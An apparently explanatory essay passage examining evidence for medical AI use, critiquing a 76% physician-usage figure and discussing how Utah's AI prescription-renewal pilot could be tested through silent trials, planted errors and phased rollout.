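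The 76% doesn't measure how much doctors rely on AI, because it counts doctors, not decisions. If every doctor sees 300 patients a month and the 76% each ask ChatGPT about one patient a month, AI plays a part in about 0.25% of cases, but if they ask about every patient, the share is 76%. Bay Area doctors are also not typical of the whole profession. The AI Futures Project itself called the study obsolete in 2025, and use has probably grown since. A sound figure for 2026 would come from asking a random sample of doctors how many of the past week's patients they had asked a model about, and how often the answer changed what they did.

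Even universal use would show only that doctors are willing to consult a model. When Alexander asks about a treatment plan, he knows the patient, can ignore the answer and makes the decision himself. In the later phases in Utah, the AI will make the decision, and most patients will get their medicine without a doctor checking first. The state treats these uses differently, since its slides for the medical board list OpenEvidence, which answers clinicians' medical questions, among the benefits available now, while Doctronic needed the state to suspend the rules.

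A doctor who uses an AI privately can learn which of its answers to doubt, at least when she later finds out how the patient did. But private use does little to build a public record. If a thousand doctors each notice one bad answer and tell nobody, no hospital can learn the error rate from them.

### What testing can settle before release

A system can provide much of the evidence of its performance before it has any authority. Testers can simulate patients with dangerous drug combinations as often as they like, which is useful because real cases may be rare. Outside testers can look for ways to trick the system. In a silent trial, the system makes decisions about real cases but nobody acts on them, so a hospital can measure its accuracy on local patients without exposing them to its mistakes.

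Doctronic's evidence before the pilot came from 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its treatment plans matched the clinicians' 99.2% of the time. That is some reason to let it try renewals, but renewing a long-term medicine is a different task, so a silent trial on renewals would have been more relevant. Phase one resembles such a trial, except that the doctor sees the AI's recommendation, which may influence her decision. Utah could check for this influence by having some doctors decide before they see the recommendation.

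Companies can also settle part of the liability in advance by buying insurance and agreeing in contracts who will pay. They can train users to overrule a system by showing them its past errors, then test them by planting wrong recommendations among the right ones. If users caught only half of the planted errors, their agreement with the other recommendations would be much weaker evidence of safety.

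Some things will show up only in real use. A doctor who catches planted errors in a one-day test may stop checking after a thousand correct renewals. Patients may answer an AI's questions less carefully once they know which answers get them their medicine. Courts will probably settle who is liable only after someone is injured and sues. Utah has left most measures of benefit to the later phases, so it doesn't yet know whether easier renewals lead patients to take their medicine more regularly.
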